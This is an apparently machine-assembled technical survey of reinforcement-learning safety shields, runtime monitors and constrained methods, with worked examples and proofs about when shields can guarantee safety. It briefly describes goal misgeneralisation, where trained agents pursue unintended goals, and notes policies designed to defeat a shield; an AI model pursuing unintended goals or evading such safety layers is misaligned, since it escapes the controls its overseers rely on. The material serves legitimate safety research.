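# Policy-agnostic safety methods in reinforcement learning: shields, runtime monitors and constraints, compared with methods that need an objective

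## Policies, objectives and what it means for a safety method to be policy-agnostic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings and picks an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to choose actions that bring more reward. The game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero used this approach, and engineers have since applied it to driving, manufacturing, trading and healthcare, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025).

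Reward alone does not make an agent safe. The agent learns what actions do by trying them, and some of them do harm. Penalizing harmful actions makes them rarer but does not rule them out, during training or afterwards. Researchers have therefore built separate safety mechanisms. Some depend only on what the agent does. For example, a component that stops a drone from flying into a wall can work the same way whatever the drone is for. Others came from thinking about an agent with an objective, and they limit how hard the agent pursues it or how much it disturbs its surroundings in the process. Whether this division is real depends on what "policy" and "objective" mean, and the two are easy to confuse.

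### States, actions and policies

The standard model for this kind of decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone on a grid with a wind from the southwest. In cell 4A, the action "north" takes the drone to cell 4B with probability *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind pushes it into cell 5B, where there is a building.

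Most textbook definitions of an MDP include a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out and defines an MDP by its states, starting state, actions and transition probabilities. This works because one can say which states are bad, and how likely each action is to lead there, without specifying a goal. Könighofer and colleagues similarly observe that an engineer who models an environment for safety purposes can drop every feature that has no bearing on safety, such as a drone's destination.

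A trajectory is a record of what happened: a state, an action, the next state, the next action, and so on. A policy is a rule that gives, for each trajectory so far, a probability distribution over the actions available now. Heck and colleagues write it as

π : finite trajectories → distributions over actions.

Some policies depend only on the current state, not the past, and some are deterministic, meaning they always choose the same action in the same situation. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) represents a policy with both properties as a list of one action for each state. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ such lists, a little over a million, and one chosen at random will seldom appear to pursue a goal.

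The definition of a policy does not depend on why an action is chosen. A program that searches for the action with the highest expected reward is a policy, and so are a network trained to copy human drivers and a random walker that picks among its options with equal probability. O'Reilly's *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search* also includes lookup tables, with a medical example: if the patient is male, over 50, has never smoked and has high blood sugar, give this medication.

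It would be a mistake to think that only the purposeful ones are dangerous. Heck and colleagues tested three agents on each of their problems: a greedy agent that optimised the reward and disregarded safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that chose uniformly at random. In a drone-delivery task with 1,859 states, and with no protection in place, the greedy agent reached a bad state with probability 0.240 and the timid one with probability 0.014. For the random agent the figure was 0.962. The agent with no aim at all was by far the most likely to crash. (This is not a law. In a power-management task from the same experiments the greedy agent was worse than the random one, 0.479 against 0.131.)

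### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Its distinguishing feature is that any violation can be identified from a finite stretch of behaviour. If a drone hits a building, for example, the trajectory up to the collision is enough to show the violation. Deadlines are also safety properties. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is violated if the drone has not arrived after 30 minutes, whatever it does later.

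Without the deadline, the requirement becomes a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. No finite flight can refute "the drone eventually arrives", since it might always arrive later. This makes liveness hard to enforce without knowing anything about the policy. A drone that hovers in place forever breaks the requirement, but no single move is the violation. Könighofer and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to keep the drone out of states from which it can no longer arrive, such as having an empty battery far from the destination. But this works only under an assumption about the policy, for instance that the agent keeps exploring at random often enough to reach the goal eventually.

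A guarantee of a good outcome can also come from a separate controller. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026), this controller already provably brings the system to a given set of states and keeps it there, though inefficiently. The learned policy is there only to improve performance.

### Trained on a reward, pursuing something else

The reward used to train a policy does not reliably show what objective the policy has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned exactly the same reward, so the reward did not distinguish between them. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation,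 an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect more systematically, though still in a toy setting. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, with a reward of +1 on arrival and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents had a second stage of training with a different target object. Brown and Young then put each agent into mazes with two objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which object it reached first. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, and shape influenced their choices more than colour. Features that had mattered in the first stage still had some influence after the second, even when the second reward had nothing to do with them, so the final reward function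 alone would have been a poor basis for predicting the agents' behaviour.

How far this generalises is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, contrasts the view that a trained agent will aim at reward itself only under narrow conditions with that of the writer gwern, who holds that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms produce agents that aim at it. The training method also seems to matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it minimises worst-case expected regret, the shortfall against the best achievable result. The practical algorithms in the same paper did better than standard training but did not always find policies that minimise this regret. Inferring a policy's objective from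 its reward may therefore be sound under some training regimes, but the fact that a policy was trained on a reward is not enough to justify the inference.

The opposite error is to see objectives everywhere. Any policy is optimal for a reward that is 1 whenever it does what it was going to do and 0 otherwise, and a constant reward makes every policy optimal, even a random one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) warns that any measure of goal-directedness must exclude this trivial result. Its own measure can do so by considering only utility functions over things other than the system's actions, such as the states it brings about. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* instead contrasts policies drawn uniformly from all policies with policies that arise by first drawing a reward function. Both proposals treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and as a property that a policy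 may lack. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a similar criterion for goal misgeneralisation, under which a goal must explain the policy's trajectories better than having no goal does, and the policy must also score low on the true reward.

An arbitrary policy is any rule that maps trajectories to actions. A policy is goal-directed if some independent objective explains its behaviour well. A guarantee for arbitrary policies therefore covers goal-directed ones, but a guarantee for goal-directed policies may not cover all policies.

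### Three ways to have an objective in hand

Safety methods that need an objective need it in some usable form, and there are three quite different ways of getting one.

The designer may have written the objective as a reward function in a program file, which is explicit and exact, so a method can compute with it. But the reward function describes the training, and the coin experiment shows how far the resulting policy may depart from it. It may not even describe what the designer wanted. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions, whether hand-written or learned, often conflate what humans want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it.

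The agent may expose scores for its options. Many learning algorithms estimate an action value, the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy π from then on:

Q^π(*s*, *a*) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ *r*(Sₜ, Aₜ) | S₀ = *s*, A₀ = *a* ].

The sum runs over time steps *t* = 0, 1, 2, …, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some algorithms rank all the available actions by their estimates of this sum, as Könighofer and colleagues note, so a safety component that rejects the agent's first choice can fall back on its second. Others train a separate network, the critic, to make the estimate. Scores are more informative than an action alone, but not every policy has them. A lookup table has none, and neither does a network whose developers discarded the critic after training. A critic's estimate of future training reward can also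 be wrong, and it may not reveal what drives the policy in situations unlike those in training.

An observer may infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, as Brown and Young did for their maze agents. They gave each object a numerical score and modelled the probability that an agent prefers object A to object B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. For 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. This is good evidence that something like a preference ordering exists. But the predictions were wrong for about one pair in ten, even though they only concerned which of two coloured shapes the agent would walk to first, and the experimenters could run a hundred episodes for every pair.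 Inference from behaviour is also limited in principle, because different objectives can produce identical behaviour.

These forms are not interchangeable, because a method designed around a written reward function may be useless to someone who has only a video of the agent.

### What "policy-agnostic" could mean

A shield is a component that blocks or replaces proposed actions it classifies as unsafe. Heck and colleagues call shielding "policy-agnostic", in contrast to two other approaches. In policy synthesis, an algorithm computes a safe policy from a model of the environment. The other approach trains a policy together with a certificate, a mathematical object that anyone can check to confirm that the policy is safe. Both approaches give a safety result for one particular policy, so anyone who switches to a different policy has to start again. The strongest kind of shield guarantees that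 *every* policy meets the safety specification when shielded.

The literature also uses "agnostic" in weaker senses. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one phase of its training procedure as agnostic to the reinforcement-learning algorithm, meaning that any standard algorithm can be used for the training. The paper also has a theorem that holds for any policy, even one that has not gone through that training. These are separate claims, and a method could satisfy the first without the second. It is safer to ask three questions about each method than to rely on the single label.

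1. What must be known about the policy? It may be enough to see the proposed action. The method may also need the probabilities the policy gives to its actions, the scores it gives them, access to its training process, or its objective.
2. For which policies does the guarantee hold? The answer may be all of them, or those in some restricted class, or only the one policy that a particular procedure produced.
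3. What must be known about everything else? This includes a model of the environment, the rules that define what counts as unsafe, and a safe fallback for when the policy's own choice will not do.

The answer to question 1 varies even among shields. A classical shield needs the current state and the agent's proposed action. Heck and colleagues use a more general form, which receives the policy's whole probability distribution over actions and keeps a record of earlier distributions. This makes no difference for a deterministic policy, but a policy that randomises has to reveal its probabilities, which a human operator or a closed commercial system might be unable or unwilling to do. The method of Malaniya and colleagues requires even more, because the policy must come with a value estimate. They call their wrapper universal, and it does attach to an already trained policy without any change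 to the training code if that estimate is available.

Question 2 separates methods that otherwise look alike. *SafeAdapt* (2026) proves that a policy will not choose an unsafe action on the task it first learned, even while its designers train it on another, but only if the policy's parameters lie inside a certified set. The theorem in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* has no such restriction. Experiments also provide evidence on question 2, though it is weaker. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a drone policy trained without any protection hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 test flights across 72 narrow mazes. The same policy hit none once it was given a layer that corrects unsafe accelerations. This result is encouraging for policies trained in roughly this way, but it cannot by itself establish anything about all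 policies, because the sample did not include a policy built to defeat the layer.

Methods that require little of the policy tend to require much more under question 3. Heck and colleagues assume full knowledge of the MDP. Könighofer and colleagues stress that every guarantee of a shield is relative to its model, so if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it, and no shield can make a camera system classify an object correctly. Malaniya and colleagues need no model of the dynamics when their wrapper runs, but they do need the fallback controller with its proof. A method can therefore be fully policy-agnostic and still be unusable by someone who has neither a model nor a fallback controller.

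### A sorting to test

We can use these questions to state the division from the start of this section as a falsifiable claim that safety methods for reinforcement-learning agents fall into two groups.

The first group needs no objective. It contains shields; runtime monitors, which check behaviour against a written rule as it unfolds; filters that correct unsafe inputs in continuous control; and constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises reward subject to limits on expected cumulative costs. The second group needs an objective that someone can write down, read off or infer. It contains impact penalties, which lower an action's score by how much it changes the world relative to some default; quantilizers, which sample from the best fraction of a trusted distribution over actions instead of taking the single best one; and anomaly detectors that raise an alarm when behaviour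 does not fit the agent's inferred goal.

This classification sorts methods by whether they need the objective, which is part of question 1, and readers may assume that it also answers question 2. Constrained MDPs seem to contradict that assumption. In their comparison of safety approaches, Malaniya and colleagues describe constrained reinforcement learning as building cost limits into the policy's training and then running the result directly. This doesn't require knowing the agent's true objective, but it does require control over its training, so the limits can't protect a policy that someone else has already trained without them. On the other side of the classification, measuring how much an action changes the world requires a default and a way to compare outcomes, and it is not obvious that either involves the agent's objective.

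This classification requires that policy-agnostic methods need only the policy's actions or their probabilities, and that their guarantees hold for every policy. It also requires that methods classed as needing an objective stop working, or lose their guarantee, without one.

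## Shields that keep every policy out of unsafe states

A shield needs to plan ahead, because one that blocked an action only when the next state was bad would often step in too late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything abnormal has happened. Computer scientists had already used such shields with reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. In 2018, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted them for reinforcement learning agents that are still learning.

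### From a rule to a table of allowed actions

The construction starts from a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". An algorithm translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one observation and one action at a time. Its current state records whatever part of the past the rule depends on. The rule "always keep the water level between 1 and 4" can be checked at each step without any history, so one ordinary state and one error state are enough. A rule about how long a valve must stay open needs more states to record when the valve last moved.

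The engineer also supplies a model of the environment, a second automaton that lists which observations can follow which actions. This model needs no probabilities and can be very coarse, but it must include everything the real environment could do. An algorithm then combines the two automata into a product, in which each state pairs a situation in the environment with the status of the rule.

The next step is to solve a safety game on the product. The agent picks an action, and then the environment, treated as an opponent, responds in any way the model allows. The agent wins if play never reaches an error state.

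The algorithm works backwards to find the states from which the agent can win. It starts with the error states as the losing set, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force play into that set, until no more states qualify. The remaining states form the winning region, where the agent can avoid every error state whatever the environment does. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the running time grows only linearly with the size of the graph.

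The shield allows an action if every possible response to it keeps the system inside the winning region. Each state in the region has at least one such action, because the algorithm removes states that have none.

### A tank with four safe levels

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as their running example. In a smaller version that is easy to solve by hand, levels 1 to 4 are safe. The tank has run dry at 0 or below and overflowed at 5 or above. An open valve changes the level by 0, 1 or 2, and a closed valve changes it by 0 or −1. The environment determines which of these changes occurs.

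| Level | Open can lead to | Closed can lead to | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1 | open |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | either |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | close |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4 | close |

Every safe level has an action that cannot lead out of the safe range, so the backward search removes only the bad levels, and all four safe levels are winning.

Now suppose that frequent switching wears out the valve, so whenever the controller changes the setting, it must keep the new one for one further step. The level alone no longer determines what the controller may do, so a state now consists of the level, the current valve setting, and whether that setting is "fresh" (just changed, so the controller must repeat it) or "free" (the controller may change it). This makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states with a safe level. Repeating the backward removal gives the following.

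| Round | States that drop out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | closed-fresh at 1; open-fresh at 3 and 4 | the compulsory action can empty the tank or make it overflow |
| 2 | closed-free at 1 | closing can empty the tank; opening can lead to open-fresh at 3 |
| 3 | closed-free and closed-fresh at 2 | closing can lead to closed-free at 1; opening, where permitted, can lead to open-fresh at 3 or 4 |
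| 4 | closed-free, closed-fresh and open-free at 3 | closing can lead to level 2 with a closed valve; opening can cause an overflow |
| 5 | all remaining states at 4; open-free and open-fresh at 1 and 2 | from 4, closing can lead to level 3 with a closed valve and opening can cause an overflow; from 1 and 2, opening can lead to open-free at 3 and closing, where permitted, can empty the tank or lead to closed-fresh at 1 |

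After five rounds the winning region is empty, so no shield exists. Opening the valve now commits the controller to two steps of inflow, which can add 4 to the level and bring it to 5 even from level 1. Once the valve has closed, the controller can therefore never safely reopen it, and the tank may run dry. If the valve stays open forever, the tank may overflow.

An empty winning region means that no controller can guarantee that the rules are followed in this environment. Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements in such cases, if possible. A slightly larger tank, in which level 5 was also safe, would make the winning region non-empty, because the controller could then open the valve at level 1 and close it again in time.

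The original tank has the same flows but holds 100 litres, and the controller must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. Combining the six states of the rule automaton with a hundred water levels gives 600, and the other two are one state for violations and one for behaviour that the model excludes. The shield blocks the controller from opening the valve above level 93, because three seconds of maximum inflow could add six litres.

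### Offering a menu or correcting a proposal

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a set of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. The replacement might be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action to which the agent assigns the highest value (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*).

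Heck and colleagues show how to convert between post-shields and pre-shields. To turn a post-shield into a pre-shield, they allow exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. To do the reverse, they replace any choice the pre-shield doesn't allow with a safe one. The two kinds can therefore enforce the same restrictions, but they require different things of the agent.

A pre-shield works only with an agent that can limit its choice to a list of allowed actions. Some common learning algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-learning, have "masked" versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, but pre-shields are difficult to integrate with others, according to Könighofer and colleagues. A post-shield only needs to intercept the proposed action before it takes effect, so it is the natural choice for a finished policy that someone else has built.

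### Why every policy becomes a safe one

Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function

B : histories × distributions over actions → distributions over actions.

A history is a trajectory together with the probability distributions from which the agent drew its actions. The shield takes a history and the policy's proposed next distribution, and returns the distribution that the agent uses. The classical shield sets the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. For example, if a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unsafe, the shielded probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If the policy proposes only unsafe actions, the shield gives each safe action equal probability.

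Applying the shield at every step turns the policy π into another policy, T(π), where

T(π)(trajectory) = B(*h*, π(trajectory))

and *h* is the history that the shielded choices have produced along that trajectory. No term in this definition refers to the policy's reward, its objective or its internal workings. Heck and colleagues then state two guarantees that one might want:

- **Strong safety:** for every policy π, the shielded policy T(π) meets the safety specification.
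- **Strong permissiveness:** if π already meets the specification, the shield leaves it alone, so T(π) = π.

Either guarantee is easy to achieve without the other. A shield can be strongly safe by ignoring the agent and always playing a safe strategy, or strongly permissive by never intervening. The classical shield achieves both if the specification requires the probability of ever reaching a bad state to be exactly zero.

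The shield guarantees strong safety by allowing only actions whose possible successor states are all in the winning region. An agent that starts in the region is therefore still in it after every step, and since the region contains no bad states, the agent never reaches one. This holds however the policy chooses among the allowed actions, so it covers greedy policies, random policies, and even policies designed to defeat the shield.

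For strong permissiveness, suppose the shield blocks an action that π would take in some situation π can reach. This action has a positive probability of leading outside the winning region, and from there every policy has a positive probability of reaching a bad state. So π has a positive probability of reaching a bad state and is not safe. The shield therefore never blocks an action that a safe policy takes.

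The second argument works because a single risky branch, however unlikely, makes the whole policy unsafe, so the shield requires no information about what the policy would have done on other branches. With a limit above zero, the shield does require this information, because a policy could take a risk on one branch and compensate for it on another.

When the model describes the environment only coarsely, Alshiekh and colleagues prove a weaker form of permissiveness, which they call minimal interference. If their shield blocks an action, then in at least one environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action would create a nonzero probability of a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. The actual environment may be different, so the shield may block harmless actions, and only a more precise model could prevent this.

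### Learning behind a shield

A shield can be active from the first step of training, when the learner has no experience of its environment. But a post-shield complicates credit assignment. Suppose the small tank (without the rule about keeping the setting) is at level 3. The learner proposes to open the valve, the shield closes it instead, and the environment returns a reward. The learner should credit this reward to closing the valve, since that was the action taken. It is less clear what the learner should record for its rejected proposal.

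Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train the learner when the shield replaces an unsafe action. The learner can record a penalty for the rejected action, which teaches it to avoid such proposals without ever carrying one out. Or it can give the rejected action the same reward as its replacement. The learner then has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, and its final policy is likely to include some. This does no harm as long as the shield replaces each of them with a safe action.

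Removing the shield after training is dangerous under both schemes. In the tank, a learner that gives equal credit to both actions doesn't learn to prefer closing the valve to opening it at level 3, so without the shield it may cause an overflow. Recording penalties pushes a learner toward closing the valve, but doesn't guarantee that its final policy always will. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore conclude that the shield must stay on after training. They reached this conclusion by reasoning and did not test it by removing the shield, but it fits the formal definition, in which strong safety is a property of T(π), and π alone may be no safer than before. Pre-shields don't solve this problem. The learner never proposes a forbidden action, so there is no need to decide how to credit one, but it also never gathers evidence against such actions.

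A learning algorithm can still converge with the shield in place. The environment and the shield together form another MDP, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs in general will also converge on this one. This holds only if the learner can observe the shield's state (for example, whether the valve setting is fresh) and the shield's way of replacing unsafe actions does not change over time.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shielded learners on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and a game resembling Pac-Man. Computing the shield took less than seven seconds in every case. The car had eight distance sensors and a neural network that learned to drive it around a block. With a shield it never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, both shielded and unshielded learners reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones reached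 it much sooner.

In a grid world with a moving obstacle, results depended on how the learner communicated with the shield. Some learners submitted a ranked list of three actions instead of one, and the shield executed the first safe action on the list. Only the learner that used such a list and recorded no penalties found the optimal path. These problems were all small, so they provide little evidence of how well shields scale. They provide better evidence that agents can learn well under constant correction, which the safety proof does not establish.

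Shielded agents also learned faster in later demonstrations. Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent to deliver packages by drone while a second drone tried to collide with it. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but the shielded one never collided and converged in a fraction of the time. In a similar pursuit task, Pranger and Könighofer found that the unshielded agent failed to learn to avoid its opponent effectively, and the number of times it was caught kept rising throughout training. A shield plausibly helps here because it takes over the hardest part of the task. Könighofer and colleagues warn that shields can also hinder learning, since experience of unsafe states can help an agent to generalise, and a restrictive shield may keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy.

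According to Pranger and Könighofer, researchers have made little use of shields because connecting one to ordinary training code used to require expertise in formal methods and much engineering. Their Python library, TempestPy, computes the risk of each action in each state once, before training, and then attaches the result to standard training code as a pre-shield or a post-shield. For the grid worlds in a companion collection, MiniGridSafe, TempestPy also generates the environment model. For other environments, the user has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. TempestPy has to list every state explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces.

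### The cost of allowing no risk

In Heck and colleagues' experiments, the classical shield reduced the probability of reaching a bad state to zero for all three agents (greedy, timid and random) in every environment. How often it interfered varied widely. In the drone-delivery task from the previous section, it allowed about 21% of the greedy agent's actions, 55% of the timid agent's and 72% of the random agent's. In a larger delivery task, it allowed almost 99% of the timid agent's actions. In a slippery 15-cell corridor with a pit, the greedy and timid agents each had a 0.125 probability of reaching the pit without a shield. There the shield allowed only 2% of each agent's actions, so the fallback actions were in effect the policy.

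Strong permissiveness protects only policies that carry no risk at all, so this does not contradict it. In a slippery or windy environment, most useful policies carry some risk. Könighofer and colleagues show the effect in a delivery task where the wind has a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course in each cell. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. A shield that allowed no risk made it fly around the buildings, and its final reward was lower. Two other shields, which allowed a small probability of collision, left the route between the buildings open.

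### Requiring something good to happen

A shield that only blocks unsafe actions would let the drone of the previous section hover forever. To enforce a liveness requirement, the shield must sometimes push the agent towards an action. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2026) does this with strategy templates, which sort certain actions into three categories. The agent must never take an *unsafe* action. It may take a *co-live* action for a while but must eventually stop. A *live group* is a set of actions that lead towards the goal. If the agent keeps returning to states where these actions are available, it must keep taking at least one of them.

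The shield enforces the template by adjusting the policy's probabilities. If the policy gives action *a* the probability μ(*a*), the shield first computes a new score:

- 0 if *a* is unsafe;
- μ(*a*) − γ*n* if *a* is co-live, where *n* is the number of times the agent has taken it;
- μ(*a*) + γ*m* if *a* belongs to a live group, where *m* counts the agent's visits to states where the group is available since it last took an action from the group.

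The shield then sets negative and very small scores to zero and rescales the rest into probabilities. For example, a robot that keeps passing the turn-off to its delivery point becomes more and more likely to take it. The parameter γ controls how quickly this happens, and the operator can change it at runtime. Anand and colleagues prove that every shielded policy that starts in the winning region satisfies the requirement, as long as the original policy gives every action some probability. If it does not, adding a little randomness to the original policy is enough.

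They also tested the method on a simulated lunar lander whose policy had learned to land safely, but not at any particular place. In 200 trials with the landing pad at random positions, the unshielded lander landed on the pad 10.5% of the time. A pure safety shield, which kept the lander from leaving the area or landing in the wrong place, raised this to 31%, and the template shield raised it to 87%. The proof does not cover this experiment, because the shield modeled a system with eight continuous variables as a crude two-dimensional grid.

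The goal of landing on the pad is part of the shield's specification, so the shield can enforce liveness without information about the policy's objective. It does require the policy's action probabilities, and it cannot be permissive in the strict sense. No individual action violates a liveness requirement, so there is no clear line between actions to block and actions to allow. Anand and colleagues prove instead that, with suitable settings, the shield lowers the probability of any given finite history compatible with the requirement by at most an arbitrarily small amount. In tests on 383 grid worlds, gentler settings (lower values of γ) preserved more of the robot's reward, but the robot visited the required region less often.

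### Looking inside the policy to save time

A shield has to check every decision, including the many that were already safe. These checks are fast for a classical shield with finitely many states. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, such a shield handled more than 2,000 queries per second, including simulation time. Checks on continuous inputs can be much slower. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured a shield for continuous inputs on five policies that steered an agent around obstacles. It prevented all collisions and overrode between 5.3% and 11% of the actions, but made the system 31 to 40 times slower.

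Even a well-trained policy can need a shield. Corsi and colleagues chose these five policies because they had performed best among more than 250, and none had collided with anything in 100 random trials. A formal verifier, a program that checks a network's behaviour on all possible inputs in a region, still found unsafe inputs for all five.

Corsi and colleagues therefore use the verifier to decide when the shield should run. Their method divides the input space into regions and looks for those in which the network always acts safely. A fast sampling procedure proposes candidates, and the verifier confirms or rejects them. The shield then runs only in the remaining regions. The combined system keeps its formal safety guarantee and, according to Corsi and colleagues, is significantly faster than one whose shield is always on.

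The method still needs no knowledge of the policy's objective, but it is no longer policy-agnostic, because the verifier must have access to the network. The map of safe regions is valid only for that network, so developers who retrain or replace the policy must repeat the verification before they can safely switch the shield off in any region.

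## Shields that allow a limited probability of harm

A classical shield blocks an action with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident just as it blocks one that is certain to cause a crash, so when every useful action carries a small risk, it blocks them all. Sometimes no risk-free policy exists.

The obvious remedy is to require that the probability of ever reaching a bad state be no higher than some limit ν above zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer et al., 2018) gives the example of an autonomous taxi with a 0.5% limit on its probability of hitting another car. Such a limit is hard to enforce because it applies to everything the taxi might do, but a shield has to judge one action at a time.

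### Comparing each action with the safest one

The shield that Jansen and colleagues propose, called a δ-shield, compares the risk of each action with the lowest risk available. Let V_min(*s*) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from state *s* that any policy can achieve. Let Q_min(*s*, *a*) be the probability of reaching one if the agent takes action *a* now and then acts as safely as possible. A model checker, which is a program that computes such probabilities from a model of the environment, supplies both numbers. The shield allows action *a* if

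δ · Q_min(*s*, *a*) ≤ V_min(*s*),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5 it allows any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one.

Because this test is relative, at least one action always passes it, even in a state where every option is dangerous. Jansen and colleagues also describe a stricter test, which caps an action's risk at a fixed level, calculated for the worst possible choices afterwards. This stricter test would bound the risk but could leave the agent with no allowed action.

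The relative test has a drawback when the safest action carries no risk. The right-hand side is then zero, so for any δ above zero the shield allows only risk-free actions, like a classical shield. Heck and colleagues found this on all their test problems, so they also tried an additive version, which limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on the game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze and tries to avoid ghosts. Leaving the dots out of the safety model reduced the number of states for one maze from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². The shield covered only the next ten steps. Over 300 training episodes in a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of its games without the shield and 84% with it. In a larger maze with two ghosts, the shield raised the win rate from 4% to 40%. With four ghosts, the agent never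 won because a ten-step horizon was too short to keep it from being surrounded, but the shield still raised its average score from −129 to 340.

When the agent stops making progress towards its reward, the shield lowers δ and allows riskier actions. This adjustment affects whether the method is policy-agnostic, because measuring progress depends on the agent's objective. The basic test does not depend on the objective.

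### How small risks add up

A δ-shield does not limit the total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still break the safety requirement with high probability, and a small example from Heck and colleagues shows how. An agent passes through three states, *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂. In each of the first two, it can take a careful step, which always succeeds, or a hasty step, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. In *s*₂, the only action also carries a risk of 0.1. Suppose the limit on total risk is 0.2.

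At *s*₀ the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, which comes from the unavoidable last step. A hasty step raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Both risks are the same at *s*₁. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both hasty steps, since 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. But taking both raises the total risk from 0.19, which is within the limit, to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which exceeds it.

Changing δ does not help. If δ is above about 0.53, the shield blocks both hasty steps, although one would be acceptable. If δ is lower, the shield allows both. On a longer path with twenty such choices, a shield with δ = 0.5 would allow a hasty step at each one, and the total risk would be about 0.89.

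The δ-shield makes a fresh comparison in each state, but whether a hasty step at *s*₁ is acceptable depends on what the agent did at *s*₀. A shield that enforces the limit without blocking too much therefore needs a record of the past. A δ-shield can even allow a single action that exceeds the limit. If the limit is 0.1 and the safest action already has a risk of 0.1, a shield with δ = 0.5 will still allow an action with a risk of 0.14.

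### Why no shield can have both guarantees

The classical shield is strongly safe, meaning that it makes every policy meet the specification, and strongly permissive, meaning that it leaves unchanged any policy that already does. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit on the probability of harm above 0 and below 1, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield has both properties.

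In the simplest case, the limit is 0.5. From the starting state, the run moves to *s*₁ or *s*₂ with equal probability. In each state, the agent can choose a safe action, which ends the run harmlessly, or a fatal action, which always leads to the bad state. Three policies are enough for the proof.

| Policy | Action in *s*₁ | Action in *s*₂ | Total risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fatal | safe | 0.5 | yes |
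| B | safe | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| C | fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield is strongly permissive. It must leave policy A unchanged because A is within the limit, so it must allow the fatal action in *s*₁. Policy B is also within the limit, so the shield must also allow the fatal action in *s*₂.

A shield's output depends only on the history and the proposed action. When the same shield is applied to policy C, these inputs match those from policy A if chance leads to *s*₁, and those from policy B if chance leads to *s*₂. The shield therefore allows the fatal action in both cases and leaves policy C unchanged. The policy reaches the bad state with probability 1, so the shield is not strongly safe.

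The example is easy to adapt to other limits. For a limit of 0.1, we can add an earlier chance event that leads into this example with probability 0.2 and otherwise ends the run harmlessly. Policies A and B then have a total risk of 0.1, and policy C has a risk of 0.2.

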